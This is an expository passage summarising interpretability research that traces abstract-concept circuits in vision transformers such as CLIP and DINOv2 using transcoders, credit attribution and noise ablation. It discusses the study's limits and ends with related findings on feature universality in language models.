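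Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced features through a CLIP transformer. They used icons for concepts such as "angry", which have no fixed appearance but are often drawn as fire or an upset face. To get readable features, they trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what part of a layer does to its input. They measured one feature's influence on a later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by how strongly the later feature responds to a small change in it, much as in the automatic search that recovered the car circuit.

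The researchers started from the score for "angry" and passed credit backwards in proportion to the positive influences. If a fire feature added 3 to the score and a face feature added 1, they would get 75% and 25% of the credit. A language model listed what was visible in the icons, and each feature's label came from what tended to appear when that feature was active.

Perceptual features, such as colours and simple shapes, received the most credit at every depth. The share for objects, abstract concepts and text grew gradually towards the end. The same broad trend appeared in DINOv2, a transformer trained without captions. Individual paths were less orderly. On some, the features came steadily closer in meaning to the final concept, but on others the similarity stayed flat, peaked early, or dipped in the middle and recovered. For icons with writing on them, a separate path led from perceptual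 features to text features.

To test whether these paths matter, the researchers added noise to features that carried half of the credit. At one of the higher noise levels, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold. Noise in a matched random set of features had a far smaller effect.

These results support the view that features become more abstract gradually, and count against the view that each level of features replaces the one before. They are weaker evidence about whether abstract features are built out of simpler ones. The researchers averaged each feature over all patches of the image, which discards the positions of the parts, and they followed only positive influences, which leaves out inhibition. In InceptionV1, the positions of the weights and the inhibition between features were among the best reasons to believe the circuits.

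Some of the labels may also be wrong. A feature labelled "fire" because it is active on icons with flames might respond to orange instead, much as Network Dissection's cat detector seemed to respond to whiskers. People classified a sample of the labels as perceptual, object, abstract or textual, and when a majority agreed on a category, it matched the automatic classification 84.6% of the time. This tests whether the labels were put in the right categories, not whether they fit the features. "Abstract" here also describes concepts that aren't visible things, such as anger, whereas a dog feature in InceptionV1 is abstract because it still responds when the pose and background change.

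### Language models

Ding, Ma and colleagues took their measure of influence from Anthropic's 2025 research on language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites that research as evidence that different architectures learn similar algorithms. It also cites studies that found neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained copies of GPT-2, and matching features in different models after sparse autoencoders had separated the mixed neurons. *Contravariance Theory* summarises surveys that found that different layers of language models encode different kinds of information. This fits the idea that later layers build on earlier ones, but a layer's contents don't show how the network computed them.
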